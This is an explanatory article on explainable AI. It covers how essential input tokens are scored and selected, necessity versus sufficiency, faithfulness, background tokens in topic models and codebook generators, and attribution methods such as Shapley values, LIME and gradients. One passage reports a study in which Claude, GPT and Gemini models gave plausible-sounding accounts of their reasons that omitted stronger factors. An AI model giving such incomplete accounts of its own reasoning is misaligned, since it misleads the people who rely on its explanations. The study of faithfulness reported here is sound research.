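# Selecting the essential input tokens in explanations of image and text predictions

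## What is an essential input token?

A machine-learning model that classifies a film review or a photograph returns a label, usually with a probability, but without an explanation. People who want an explanation often settle for a selection of the few words or image regions that drove the output. They select from the input tokens, which are the units that software divides every input into before the model computes anything. An essential token is, roughly, one that the output depended on, and people tend to call the rest background. Both terms are imprecise, because "essential" covers two properties that a token can have separately, and "background" covers three.

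### Word pieces, patches and codebook tokens

In text, a token is a word or a piece of one. Software splits long or rare words into common fragments so that a model with a limited vocabulary can still process them. *Context Collapse* (2026) gives the example of "understand", which may be split into the tokens "un", "der" and "stand". "I understand the plot" would then be six tokens, and a selection could include "der", which means nothing to a reader by itself. The examples below use whole words for simplicity.

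For a photograph, a token is usually a patch. Many image classifiers divide the picture into equal squares. For example, a 224 by 224 pixel image divided into squares 16 pixels wide has 14 rows of 14 patches, or 196 in total. In a photograph of a duck on a lake, a few patches show an eye or part of the bill, and many show only water.

Some image generators use a different unit, the codebook token. A codebook is a fixed dictionary of visual elements that the generator learned from a large set of pictures. In *Concept-Centric Token Interpretation for Vector-Quantized Generative Models*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) describe a generator that takes a label such as "dog" and predicts a sequence of codebook entries. It then looks up the list of numbers that stands for each entry, arranges these lists in a square grid and decodes the grid into an image. Their experiments use a 16 by 16 grid,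 which holds 256 codebook tokens. The same entry can fill several positions and appear in thousands of images, much as a word recurs across texts, so its occurrences can be counted. Patches can't be counted this way, at least not directly, because each belongs to a single photograph.

### Scores and selections

An explanation can score every token or select only some of them. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) represents the scores as a vector $\phi$, with one attribution score for each of the $d$ tokens, and the selection as a set $R \subseteq \{1,\dots,d\}$, without scores. The common way to turn scores into a selection is to keep the $k$ highest-scoring tokens.

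Selecting the $k$ highest-scoring tokens loses information. Suppose four tokens score 0.40, 0.38, 0.37 and 0.01. Setting $k=2$ drops a token that matters almost as much as the two kept, while $k=4$ includes one that has almost no effect. Someone has to choose $k$, because the model doesn't determine it.

Explanations also differ in scope. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, distinguish local attributions, which depend on the particular input, from global ones, which are a property of the model alone. An explanation of a class falls between the two. It describes what the model generally uses to recognize ducks, for example, rather than why it called one particular picture a duck. Yang and colleagues try to explain both single predictions and classes. For each image, they take the $n$ highest-scoring tokens. For the class, they pool those lists over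 many images and keep the $k$ tokens that occur most often. A token that decides the prediction for one image but is missing from nearly all the others will therefore top that image's list without making the list for the class.

### Necessary tokens and sufficient tokens

A classifier might label the review "great film, superb cast" positive, and still do so if either "great" or "superb" is removed. Each adjective is sufficient, meaning that it preserves the prediction when everything else is removed, so neither is necessary on its own. The pair is necessary, though, because removing both adjectives leaves "film, cast", which provides no basis for a positive prediction.

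In the phrase "not bad", both words are necessary for a positive prediction, and neither is sufficient alone. Removing "not" makes the prediction negative, and removing "bad" leaves almost no sentiment to classify.

Bharti, Yi and Sulam (2024), in *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)*, turn this into definitions. Let $f(x)$ be the model's prediction for an input $x$, and let $f_S(x)$ be its average prediction when the tokens in a set $S$ keep their values and random substitutes replace all the others. Write $S^c$ for the tokens outside $S$, and $f_\emptyset$ for the average prediction when substitutes replace everything. Measuring distance by the plain difference, $S$ is sufficient to within a tolerance $\epsilon$ if

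$$|f(x) - f_S(x)| \le \epsilon,$$

and necessary to within $\epsilon$ if

$$|f_{S^c}(x) - f_\emptyset| \le \epsilon.$$

Necessity here requires that removing $S$ lower the prediction to what it would be with no information. This is stricter than ordinary usage, in which a token is necessary if removing it lowers the model's support at all. Both conditions also depend on the reference input, the content that replaces the missing tokens.

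The whole input passes both tests trivially, so a selection is informative only if it is small. *Self-Explaining Neural Networks for Business Process Monitoring* (2025) adds that larger sets are generally more likely to be sufficient. Kelly and Chockler (2025) found an exception, reported in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*. A small set of pixels was enough for a network to answer "ladybug", but adding at most twenty more pixels from the same photograph changed the answer to a newt. Given the full photograph, the network answered "ladybug" again.

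For a whole class, *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (2021) expresses the sufficiency of $x$ for $y$ as the conditional probability $P(y \mid x)$ and its necessity as $P(x \mid y)$. For example, "superb" has high sufficiency but low necessity for the positive class if nearly every review that contains it is positive but hardly any positive review contains it.

A single importance score can't show whether a token is sufficient or necessary for a prediction. Shapley values, a popular family of attribution scores, are based on adding the words of a review one at a time, in every possible order, and scoring each word by how much it raises the output on average. Suppose the output is 1 for a positive verdict and 0 for anything else. In "great film, superb cast", either adjective is sufficient, so whichever comes first raises the output to 1 and the other adds nothing. Each adjective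 averages ½. In "not bad", both words are necessary, so the output rises to 1 only when the second one is added. Each word again averages ½.

Something very similar happens with real classifiers. In *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers*, Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2022) studied hate-speech detectors. For these, the word "women" in "I hate women" should be necessary, since "I hate oranges" isn't hate speech, but far from sufficient. Their method blanks out some of the words, has a language model fill the gaps with harmless text, and runs the classifier again. A word's necessity is the share of versions in which replacing it changes the prediction, and its sufficiency is the share in which the prediction stays the same when other words are replaced. On hateful sentences about Muslims, two of their six classifiers gave the word "Muslims" almost the same average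 score under SHAP, a standard Shapley-based tool (0.39 and 0.37), but its sufficiency was 0.82 in one and 0.41 in the other. The classifier with the higher sufficiency flagged 78% of neutral or friendly sentences about Muslims as abusive, compared with 22% for the other. The study covered only six classifiers and two target groups, but here the SHAP score hid a difference that someone checking for bias needs to see.

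The same is true of images. When Bharti and colleagues explained a network that detects bleeding in brain scans, their sufficient sets marked one or two haemorrhages but never all of them, while their necessary sets covered at least part of every one. As with the praise in "great film, superb cast", one haemorrhage is enough for the diagnosis, so no single one is needed.

The size of a sufficient set also depends on what the set must reproduce. Kelly and Chockler's tool needed about 4% of the image, on average, to reproduce the label, and about 53% to reproduce the model's confidence as well.

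### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes faithful explanations, which accurately reflect how the model reached its output, from plausible ones, which convince people. Researchers often measure plausibility by how much a selection overlaps with the words that human annotators marked, as *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) notes. A high overlap shows only that the selection resembles what a person would have picked.

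The input tokens a model relies on can differ from the ones people expect. *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (2019) describes networks that classify a photograph from small patches. These networks often recognised the tench, a large freshwater fish, by fingers in front of a greenish background, presumably because anglers are often photographed holding their catch. A faithful selection for "tench" would highlight the fingers, though most people would think the explanation was faulty. Highlighting the fish would satisfy them but misdescribe how the model made its prediction.

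Jacovi and Goldberg argue against testing faithfulness by checking whether explanations help people. They describe an invented system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Although the highlights are random, users soon get better at telling good answers from bad, because sensible-looking highlights go with correct answers.

Faithfulness and plausibility need not conflict. *Does Faithfulness Conflict with Plausibility?* (2024) found, on three text tasks, that methods which were good at finding influential words also tended to agree with human-style explanations. However, GPT-4 wrote those explanations, so the agreement is with a language model's imitation of human explanations.

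Language models can also name the reasons for their own outputs, but these explanations can sound fine and still leave out a stronger factor. In *Necessary or Sufficient?*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) asked Claude, GPT and Gemini models to match clients with financial advisors or rate the risk of prompts, and to name the three factors that counted most. They then changed or isolated each factor to see how the output responded. In about 58% of the advisor answers, some unnamed factor scored higher than the weakest named one, whether they measured necessity or sufficiency. For risk ratings, the rates were 25.8% for necessity and 8.9% for sufficiency. The gap between the two tasks is partly due to the number of unnamed factors that might beat the weakest named one, since a client profile has fifteen and a risky prompt usually has one or none.

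Shanklin and colleagues identify a gap in faithfulness too, which is that selecting tokens doesn't specify what is being claimed about them. For example, highlighting "great" in "great film, superb cast" is accurate if it means that the word was enough for the prediction, but false if it means that the prediction depended on the word. Tests that remove the selected tokens can therefore rank two selections in the opposite order from tests that keep only those tokens, without either test being faulty.

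### Three meanings of background

In the earlier example of the duck on the lake, the water is background in the sense that it is outside the object. *Salient ImageNet* (2021) draws the line there, between attributes that are always part of the object's definition (core) and attributes that tend to occur alongside it (spurious). But people also call content background when it is common to all classes and so can't distinguish them, or when the model doesn't use it. Whether the water is background in either of these senses depends on the other classes and on the model.

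| Content of the duck picture | Outside the object? | Common to all classes? | Unused by the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water, where the other classes are swans and coots on lakes and the model ignores it | yes | yes | yes |
| Water, where the other class is chickens and the model ignores it | yes | no | yes |
| Water, where the other class is chickens and the model relies on it | yes | no | no |
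| Grey light, equally frequent in every class, which the model uses to correct the colour of the plumage | yes | yes | no |
| Feathers, where the other class is chickens and the model ignores them | no | yes | yes |

The row with the chickens and the reliant model shows a familiar failure, which also occurs in real classifiers. The grey light is stranger, because it is unclear how something that carries no information about the class could help a model.

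*cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) gives a medical example. A doctor tests a patient for diabetes by measuring blood glucose, but the patient has eaten breakfast. In the paper's simplified formula, the reading is 85, plus 0.4 for each unit of carbohydrate eaten, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus noise. Breakfast is unrelated to whether the patient has diabetes. Yet a reading of 125 is what a healthy person would show after 100 units of carbohydrate, while the same reading on an empty stomach suggests diabetes. A good model therefore uses breakfast to correct the glucose reading, and conventional Shapley values give breakfast some importance.

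Statisticians call such a variable a suppressor. Haufe and colleagues suggest that lighting, weather and objects that partly hide the one being classified can be suppressors in image classification. They consider it a defect for an attribution method to give importance to suppressors, because people take importance to mean association with the class. They are right if the reader wants to know what the class looks like, but an explanation of which tokens would change this model's output should include the grey light.

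Papers often shift from one meaning of "essential" to another. Yang and colleagues want to explain "dog" without the tokens that stand for sky or terrain, and they describe explanations that include such tokens as cluttered with irrelevant information. Sky is not part of the dog, but whether it is irrelevant to a model trained on many images of dogs outdoors is a separate, empirical question.

### Debugging and auditing

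The distinctions matter most to people who act on a selection. A developer who traces a wrong prediction to the water can look for more pictures of ducks on land, but if the selection was merely plausible, that effort is misdirected. Auditors use selections to look for bias. Yang and colleagues asked an image generator for a "doctor" without specifying race. Per image, they counted 8.55 codebook tokens they had linked to white doctors and 2.32 they had linked to black doctors.

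United States law requires a lender that refuses someone credit to state the principal reasons, partly so that applicants can see where they fell short. Shanklin and colleagues explain that these reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered. Suppose an applicant has a low income and a short credit history, and either is a sufficient reason for refusal. A notice that gives only the income is accurate but incomplete. If the applicant finds a better-paid job and applies again, the lender will still refuse because of the short credit history.

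## Why are the most frequent tokens often background?

The simplest way to explain a whole class is to count its tokens. Suppose an image generator has produced thousands of pictures of birds, and we list the codebook tokens that fill the most positions in them. (Yang and colleagues compare their own explanations with a count of this kind.) The top token will probably be sky, because sky covers much more of a typical bird picture than a beak does. But sky also covers much of the pictures of aeroplanes, kites and churches, so a frequency list doesn't separate how typical a token is of birds from how common it is in pictures generally. Sky is background in two senses, since it is outside the object and common to nearly all classes.

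Text has the same problem with stopwords, words such as "the" and "of" that occur everywhere and reveal little about the subject. Most remedies come from work on topic models for document collections. They need only token counts, so they also work for codebook tokens.

### Why a good fit needs the common words

The best-known topic model is latent Dirichlet allocation, or LDA. Blei, Ng and Jordan (2003), in *Latent Dirichlet Allocation*, treat each document as if someone had produced it by this recipe:

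1. Choose the number of words.
2. Draw a mixture of topics for the document, such as 70% schools and 30% health. The mixture comes from a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over sets of proportions that add up to 1.
3. For each word, draw one topic from that mixture, then draw a word from the topic's own distribution over the vocabulary.

Nobody writes like this, and the recipe ignores word order, but it is useful in reverse. Given only the documents, software searches for the topics that would make those documents most probable. It repeatedly estimates which topic each occurrence of a word came from, then sets the word's probability in a topic in proportion to how many of its occurrences are assigned to that topic.

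Common words get into topics at that step. Let $\beta_{tw}$ be the probability of word $w$ in topic $t$, let $\pi_t$ be the share of all word occurrences that the software assigns to topic $t$, and let $b_w$ be the word's share of the whole collection. Every occurrence has to go to some topic, or be divided among several, so

$$\sum_t \pi_t\,\beta_{tw} = b_w.$$

If "the" makes up 6% of the collection, topics must give it a probability of 6% on average, weighted by their size. One topic can give it less only if another gives it more. Even a topic that is clearly about schools may give "school" a probability of only 2%, because the rest is spread over hundreds of other words. A list of the topic's most probable words will then rank "the" above "school".

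Fan, Doshi-Velez and Miratrix (2017), in *Assessing Topic Model Relevance*, measured how common stopwords are in topics fitted to three collections: 656,972 posts from online autism support communities, 49,558 short reports of workplace accidents, and 403 abstracts from a machine-learning conference. "The" appears in 74% of the posts, 93% of the accident reports and 99% of the abstracts. They fitted 20 topics to each collection and checked the 30 most probable words in each topic against a standard list of 127 stopwords. Stopwords made up 76% of these words for the autism posts, 39% for the accident reports and 8% for the abstracts, which contain many technical terms.

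The usual remedy is to delete stopwords before fitting the model, as Blei and colleagues did with 16,000 newswire articles. Some general words still remained. "New" was the top word in the topic they named "Arts" and also appeared under "Budgets", while "state" appeared under both "Budgets" and "Education". Part of the "new" in "Arts" presumably comes from "New York", since "York" is also on the list and the model treats each word separately. Blei and colleagues used the word "topic" for its intuitive appeal and made "no epistemological claims" for the distributions beyond their usefulness.

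A standard list also misses words that are common only in a particular collection. In the autism posts these include "child", "son" and "parent", and in the accident reports "employee" and "hospitalized". Xue, Le Bras and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Exploration of Stopword Probabilities in Topic Models*, give the example of "coronavirus" in a medical collection from 2020. They tried to detect such words automatically by training a classifier on how evenly a word spreads over the topics of 4,920 university publications. As examples of topic words, they gave it the two most relevant words from each of 30 topics. The trained classifier still flagged five of those examples, "data", "model", "study", "use" and "this", as likely stopwords, which suggests that even a topic's top two words can be filler.

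Xue and colleagues also noticed that people disagree about the ambiguous cases, which isn't surprising. The word "autism" doesn't help distinguish posts on an autism forum, but it would be among the most informative words in a general medical collection.

### Dividing by the overall share

An obvious correction is to divide a token's share of the class by its share of the whole collection. The result is the token's lift:

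$$\text{lift}(w,t) = \frac{\beta_{tw}}{b_w}.$$

A lift of 1 means that the token is as common in the class as it is overall. If sky makes up 20% of the tokens in bird pictures and 18% of tokens overall, its lift is only 1.1. A beak token that makes up 2% of the tokens in bird pictures and 0.1% overall has a lift of 20. In this example, lift ranks beak above sky, as one would want.

A rare "speck" token, for a small smudge of colour, might make up 0.01% of bird tokens and 0.0002% of all tokens. Its lift is 50, higher than the beak's, although at 256 tokens per picture it appears only about once in every 39 bird pictures. Lift is unreliable for rare tokens because a few accidental occurrences can make it very high. If birds are 2% of the collection, the highest possible lift is 50, and a token that occurs only once, in a bird picture, reaches it.

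Sievert and Shirley (2014), in *LDAvis*, a tool for browsing topic models, combine frequency and lift in a score they call relevance:

$$r(w,t \mid \lambda) = \lambda \log \beta_{tw} + (1-\lambda)\log\frac{\beta_{tw}}{b_w}.$$

The user sets the weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. A weight of 1 ranks tokens by frequency alone, and a weight of 0 ranks them by lift alone. With natural logarithms, the three bird tokens score as follows.

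| Token | Share of bird tokens | Share of all tokens | Lift | $\lambda=1$ | $\lambda=0.6$ | $\lambda=1/3$ | $\lambda=0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sky | 20% | 18% | 1.1 | **−1.61** | **−0.92** | −0.47 | 0.11 |
| Beak | 2% | 0.1% | 20 | −3.91 | −1.15 | **0.69** | 3.00 |
| Speck | 0.01% | 0.0002% | 50 | −9.21 | −3.96 | −0.46 | **3.91** |

Sky ranks first at weights of 1 and 0.6, the beak at 1/3, and the speck at 0. The beak ranks first for any weight between about 0.15 and 0.56. That range is fairly wide, but the counts give the user no reason to choose a weight inside it. A user can find a weight that selects the beak if they already know it is the right answer, but otherwise they have to take a weight from another source.

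Sievert and Shirley tried to find a good weight by experiment. They fitted 50 topics to 13,695 messages from 20 internet discussion groups. One topic came mostly from the motorcycle group, with some messages about cars and electronics. Its top five terms by frequency alone were "out", "up" and placeholders for e-mail addresses, one-digit numbers and two-digit numbers. At a weight of 1/3, the top five were "oil", "plastic", "pipes", "fluid" and "lights".

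They then recruited 29 colleagues, who went through all 50 topics. For each topic, a participant saw five terms, ranked with a randomly chosen weight, and picked which of three discussion groups had contributed most of the topic's words. Everyone got the same seven topics right and the same one wrong, whatever the weight. On topics of middling difficulty, participants did best with a weight of about 0.6, where they were right an estimated 70% of the time, compared with about 63% near 1 and about 53% near 0.

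So some correction for overall frequency helped, and relying on lift alone did more harm than relying on frequency alone. The figure of 0.6 is much less certain, because the standard errors on the two coefficients that determine the curve were more than a third of the coefficients, so the true peak could easily be elsewhere. The figure also comes from lists of five English words, and in the bird example it selects sky. Other researchers choose a weight without such a test. For instance, *Exploring Topic Trends in COVID-19 Research Literature using Non-Negative Matrix Factorization* (2025) uses 0.5 to count both parts equally.

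The participants were also guessing a label from a list of words, with no classifier involved, so the study has no bearing on faithfulness.

### Requiring both frequency and exclusivity

Relevance lets a very high score on one component make up for a low score on the other. That is how sky wins at 0.6 with a lift of hardly more than 1. Airoldi and Bischof (2012), in *A Poisson convolution model for characterizing topical content with word frequency*, wanted to prevent this. Their FREX score, short for frequency and exclusivity, replaces both quantities with ranks and takes a harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower of the two:

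$$\text{FREX} = \left(\frac{w}{E} + \frac{1-w}{F}\right)^{-1}.$$

$F$ is the proportion of tokens that are no more frequent in the topic than the token being scored, $E$ is the proportion that are no more exclusive to the topic, and $w$ is the weight on exclusivity, normally 0.5. A token's exclusivity is its rate in the topic divided by the sum of its rates in a set of comparison topics.

Suppose the beak is at 0.95 for both frequency and exclusivity, sky is at 0.999 for frequency but 0.40 for exclusivity, and the speck is at 0.10 for frequency and 0.99 for exclusivity. The combined score is then 0.95 for the beak, 0.57 for sky and 0.18 for the speck. An ordinary average would have given the speck 0.55, even though it is one of the rarest tokens in the codebook.

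A token's score depends on the comparison set. Airoldi and Bischof took news articles that editors had sorted into a tree of subjects and compared each subject with its neighbours. This lowers the scores of "said" and "would", which are common everywhere, and also of "price" and "market", which are common throughout the branch on financial markets. Likewise, the water in the duck picture would score high in a comparison with chickens but low in one with swans and coots.

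But changing the ranking does not fix a poor estimate. Airoldi and Bischof fitted LDA to 2,246 documents after deleting stopwords and proper nouns. When they listed the five most frequent words for each of 100 topics, only 52% of the listed words were unique. Re-ranking the same topics by FREX raised this to 97%. They then asked people to find an intruder from another topic among five words from one topic. For the 100-topic model, people succeeded about 40% of the time with either kind of list. The re-ranked lists also got the lowest coherence ratings of the methods compared. Re-ranking improved intruder detection only when the model had few topics.

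Rare words are again the likely cause. LDA estimates each topic's word probabilities without comparing a word's rates across topics, so it exaggerates the differences for rare words, and exclusivity is calculated from those differences. Airoldi and Bischof's model pulls a word's rates in different topics towards one another unless the data strongly separate them. With FREX lists from that model, people found the intruder 70 to 80% of the time, even with 100 topics. For token counts in images, this suggests stabilizing the estimates for rare tokens before taking ratios of small numbers.

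### Giving common words a topic of their own

Lift and FREX reorder each topic's words without changing the topics themselves. The modeller can also change the fit: since the model has to account for every occurrence of "the", the modeller can include a component for them.

The standard settings of LDA treat all topics as equally likely in advance. This is reasonable for topics like schools and health but wrong for a topic made of "the", "a" and "of", which appears in nearly every document. *Rethinking LDA* (Wallach, Mimno and McCallum) lets some topics be more common than others across the whole collection. It tests this on 1,016 patent abstracts about carbon nanotechnology, with the stopwords left in. Under the standard settings, a typical topic began "a field emission an electron the". When topics could differ in frequency, the most heavily used one began "the a of to and is in", and another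 began "carbon nanotubes nanotube catalyst". The common words had mostly collected in a few topics that a reader can skip.

Wallach and colleagues prefer this to hand-made deletion lists partly because a long custom list can delete meaningful words. In the machine-learning literature, such a list would delete "model" and "data", which are very common there but still meaningful.

Fan and colleagues go further and use a prior to steer words toward particular topics. The prior works like invented word counts added before the software processes any documents. One topic gets an invented count of one for every word in the vocabulary, which leaves it free to absorb the stopwords. In the other topics, each word's invented count is proportional to its TF-IDF score, a standard measure that is high for words used heavily in a few documents and close to zero for words found in almost all of them. A second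 version adds large counts for words from public lists, such as a medical database's catalogue of symptoms and diseases.

On the autism posts, the share of stopwords among the top 30 words dropped from 76% to 10% with the TF-IDF prior and 9% with the keyword version. Fan and colleagues also asked ten people to mark low-information words in the topics from three models, without giving them examples of what to mark. The judges marked 71% of the words from ordinary LDA, 26% when the standard stopwords had been deleted first, and 17% with the TF-IDF prior. Deletion achieved most of the reduction, and the prior removed some of the low-information words that deletion missed. The test was small, used one collection, and left out a strong competitor, LDA with stopwords deleted and its settings tuned to the data.

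Tuned LDA with deletion did well on the accident reports. Two experts in labour law had listed the words they considered important, and these made up 51% of its top words, compared with 17% for LDA with the keyword prior and 7% with the TF-IDF prior.

### Scores that reward stopwords

Part of the reason this problem lasts is that researchers often grade topics automatically, and Fan and colleagues show that two standard grades can favour the wrong topics. The first, coherence, measures how often a topic's top words $v_1,\dots,v_M$ appear in the same documents:

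$$\text{coherence}(t) = \sum_{i<j} \log\frac{D(v_i,v_j)+1}{D(v_i)},$$

where $D$ counts the documents that contain a word or a pair of words. Two stopwords that both occur in all of 1,000 documents contribute $\log(1001/1000)$, or almost exactly 0. Suppose "school" and "teacher" each occur in 100 documents and share 30 of them. They contribute $\log(31/100)$, about −1.2, which is worse, although they plainly belong together. In the autism posts, "and" and "the" occur together in 58% of documents, while "autism" and "child" do so in only 3%.

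The second grade uses pointwise mutual information (PMI), $\log\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$, which compares how often two words occur together with how often they would by chance. The topic's grade is the median PMI over pairs of its top words, usually with probabilities taken from an outside source such as Wikipedia. Fan and colleagues argue that stopwords maximise this grade too, but that doesn't quite follow from the formula. Two words that occur in every document have a PMI of $\log 1 = 0$, whereas two rare words that tend to occur together can score far above 0.

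In practice, however, a PMI of 0 would have been a very good score. Every reported average is negative, between about −1.4 and −3.6, because the more specific words so seldom occur together. In all three collections, ordinary LDA with its stopwords left in scored better than every model with the new priors on both PMI and the coherence of the top ten words. Choosing a model by either score would therefore have meant picking the one whose topics were full of "the" and "and".

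The proposed replacement is the average log lift of a topic's top 30 words. It falls as stopwords increase, and in two of the collections it rises with the share of words that experts had marked (for the conference abstracts, words from the paper titles stood in for the experts' choices). It fails on the accident reports, where the TF-IDF prior had the highest average lift, 5.87, but only 7% expert-marked words, while tuned LDA with deletion had 3.46 and 51%. A possible reason, suggested by the speck in the bird pictures, is that average lift rises when obscure words replace useful ones, as well as when common words leave the list. The comparison is also a little circular, since the priors and the measure both penalise words that are common across the collection.

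### A background distribution and a switch

Chemudugunta, Smyth and Steyvers, in *Modeling General and Specific Aspects of Documents with a Probabilistic Topic Model*, build the separation into the model itself. Their "special words with background" model adds a switch $x$ to every word in a document. If $x=0$, the word comes from a topic, as in LDA. If $x=1$, it comes from a distribution that belongs to this document alone, and if $x=2$, from a background distribution that the whole collection shares. The probability of word $w$ in document $d$ adds up the three routes:

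$$p(w \mid d) = p(x{=}0 \mid d)\sum_t p(w \mid t)\,p(t \mid d) + p(x{=}1 \mid d)\,p'(w \mid d) + p(x{=}2 \mid d)\,p''(w).$$

Nobody sets the switches by hand. The software estimates them together with the topics, by working out which route makes each word most probable.

The model learned lists of background words that a custom stopword list for each collection might contain, without anyone having to write one. For machine-learning papers the list includes "set", "number", "results" and "problem", for patents "fig", "claim" and "invent" (a stem that covers "invention"), and for newswire articles "nation" and "presid". The route for special words captured names and unusual words. In a *New York Times* article about the railway company CSX and its chairman John Snow, the model was likely to treat "CSX" and "Snow" as special because they occur several times there and seldom anywhere else.

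Background accounted for only 5 to 11% of the words in the four collections that Chemudugunta and colleagues studied. The special route accounted for a larger share than background in every collection, from 11% in the newswire articles to 58% in the patents. Long documents have more room for details that no general topic covers.

Applied to the bird pictures, such a model could handle both troublesome tokens. It would tend to assign sky to the shared background distribution, and it would assign the speck to the special route if the speck occurred mostly in a few pictures. The beak would stay in a bird topic, where someone explaining the class would look for it.

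### Frequency inside a model

These methods all count words or tokens in a collection, but frequency also causes trouble in explanations that start from a model's internal activity. Some researchers fit topic models to the embeddings of a transformer, the lists of numbers that this common type of network computes for its tokens. Others use a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to break a language model's internal activity into many separate features. They then try to describe each feature in words, usually by collecting the passages that activate it most strongly.

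In *Interpreting and Steering LLMs with Mutual Information-based Explanations on Sparse Autoencoders*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found that the passages that activate a feature often repeat a single phrase. The evidence for one feature was just "CSV", the name of a file format, repeated. They explain this with an argument borrowed from topic models. A text of $N$ words has one overall subject but $N$ local word choices, so features learned word by word will mostly record local patterns, and these patterns will dominate the passages that activate the features. Wu and colleagues call this frequency bias.

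Their alternative draws on a fixed vocabulary, where each word appears once however common it is in text. It looks for words that match the feature strongly, and more strongly than they match other features. A word that matches every feature scores low, as a word found in every document does in TF-IDF. They count 67% of the features that were active in their test texts as successfully explained, compared with 59% for the usual method and 39% for a variant that trims the passages.

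GPT-4o graded each list of words by summarising it and then judging how well the words fitted the summary. This favours lists that share a theme, but it doesn't test whether the feature responds to that theme. If a feature responds to the letters "CSV" and little else, the dull, repetitive explanation is the faithful one.

### What counting leaves out

The bird pictures might also contain reeds, since many of the birds are standing in marshes. If reeds make up 3% of bird tokens and 0.15% of all tokens, their lift is 20, the same as the beak's. Because reeds are also more frequent than beaks, their relevance is higher at every weight above 0. At a weight of 0.6, reeds rank first, with a relevance of −0.91 against −0.92 for sky. FREX wouldn't rank reeds below the beak either, if the two are equally exclusive. A background distribution wouldn't absorb reeds, since they are rare in most other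 pictures.

Reeds are background only in the sense that they are outside the object. The corrections above all target tokens that are common to all classes, and reeds aren't. A person can tell that a reed is not part of a bird, but only by looking at the pictures with some idea of what a bird is.

Token counts from the pictures can't show whether a model uses the reeds. Two classifiers could be trained on the same pictures, with one recognising birds by their beaks and the other by the reeds. Every share, lift and relevance score would be the same for both, so no formula that uses only these counts could tell the classifiers apart.

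These methods can also make the opposite error and discard a token the model used. The grey light in the duck example would have a lift of exactly 1, so any of them would discard it. To find out how the reeds or the light affect a classifier's prediction, someone has to examine the classifier itself, for instance by covering the reeds and checking whether its score for "bird" drops.

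## How do attribution methods score and select tokens?

Covering the reeds and running the classifier again is a simple attribution method known as occlusion, or leave-one-out. You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, write the score of token $i$ as

$$\text{LOO}_i = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus i}),$$

where $x_{\setminus i}$ is the input with grey pixels, a mask token or some other reference input in place of that token. A photograph with 196 patches needs 196 extra runs.

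An invented classifier makes the methods easier to compare. Suppose only three patches of a bird picture affect its score for "bird": the left half of the beak ($b_1$), the right half ($b_2$) and some reeds ($r$). Each value is 1 when the patch is visible, 0 when it is grey, and in between when it is partly faded. The score is

$$f = 0.7\,\min(1,\; b_1 + b_2) + 0.3\,r.$$

The full picture scores 1. Either half of the beak adds 0.7 to the score, and the other half then adds nothing more, so the halves are redundant. The classifier also uses the reeds, although they are outside the object.

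Occlusion assigns a score of 0 to each half of the beak and 0.3 to the reeds. These scores are accurate as measures of necessity, since neither half is necessary while the other is visible. But anyone who reads them as measures of importance will wrongly conclude that the classifier ignores beaks.

### Trying combinations of tokens

The Shapley values from the review examples avoid this, because they also count what a token adds when others are missing. Let $v(S)$ be the classifier's score when only the tokens in $S$ are visible. With $d$ tokens in the set $N$, the Shapley value of token $i$ is

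$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

The fraction is the probability that exactly the tokens in $S$ come before $i$ in a random order. For the left half of the beak, there are four cases.

| Already visible | Weight | Gain from adding the left half |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/3 | 0.7 |
| Right half | 1/6 | 0 |
| Reeds | 1/6 | 0.7 |
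| Right half and reeds | 1/3 | 0 |

The weighted sum is 0.35. The right half also gets 0.35, and the reeds get 0.3 because they add that much in every case. The three scores add up to 1, the difference between the full picture and a grey one. This property is called completeness, and occlusion lacks it.

Calculating these scores exactly takes a lot of computation. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a taxonomy of these methods that draws on 105 works, put the practical limit at about 20 tokens. A picture with 196 patches has about $10^{59}$ subsets. Software therefore estimates the scores by averaging the gains over randomly sampled orders.

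LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, fits a simple model to the classifier's behaviour near one input. It hides random sets of tokens, records the classifier's scores, and finds the coefficients that minimise

$$\sum_z \pi(z)\Bigl(f(z) - \phi_0 - \sum_i \phi_i z_i\Bigr)^2,$$

usually with a penalty that keeps the number of nonzero coefficients small. Here $z_i$ is 1 if token $i$ is visible and 0 if not, and the weight $\pi(z)$ is larger for versions that resemble the original. The coefficients $\phi_i$ are the attribution scores.

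The weights can change the ranking. If all eight versions of the bird picture count equally and there is no penalty, each half of the beak gets 0.35 and the reeds get 0.3. If each hidden patch cuts a version's weight to a third, each half gets 0.175 and the reeds rank first, because most of the weight goes to versions in which the other half of the beak is still visible. As the weighting becomes more local, the scores approach those of occlusion.

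KernelSHAP, a member of the SHAP family, uses the set of weights that makes the coefficients equal to the Shapley values, provided the fit is exact for the full and the fully hidden input.

### Gradients, noise and paths

Gradient methods don't hide anything. They calculate how fast the output would change if a token's values changed very slightly, which takes one forward and one backward pass however many tokens there are. For a class score $S_c$, the gradient map is

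$$M_c(x) = \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x}.$$

Many methods then multiply the gradient by the input value to estimate the token's contribution.

For the bird picture, $b_1+b_2$ is 2, well above the cap of 1, so fading either half slightly has no effect. The gradients are 0, 0 and 0.3. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) uses the same capped function with a single input, set to 2. The output rises from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 2, but the gradient at 2 is zero, which is called saturation. Sarpong and Commey give a smoother example, $1-e^{-5x}$, which rises by 0.993 between 0 and 1 but has a gradient of only 0.034 at 1.

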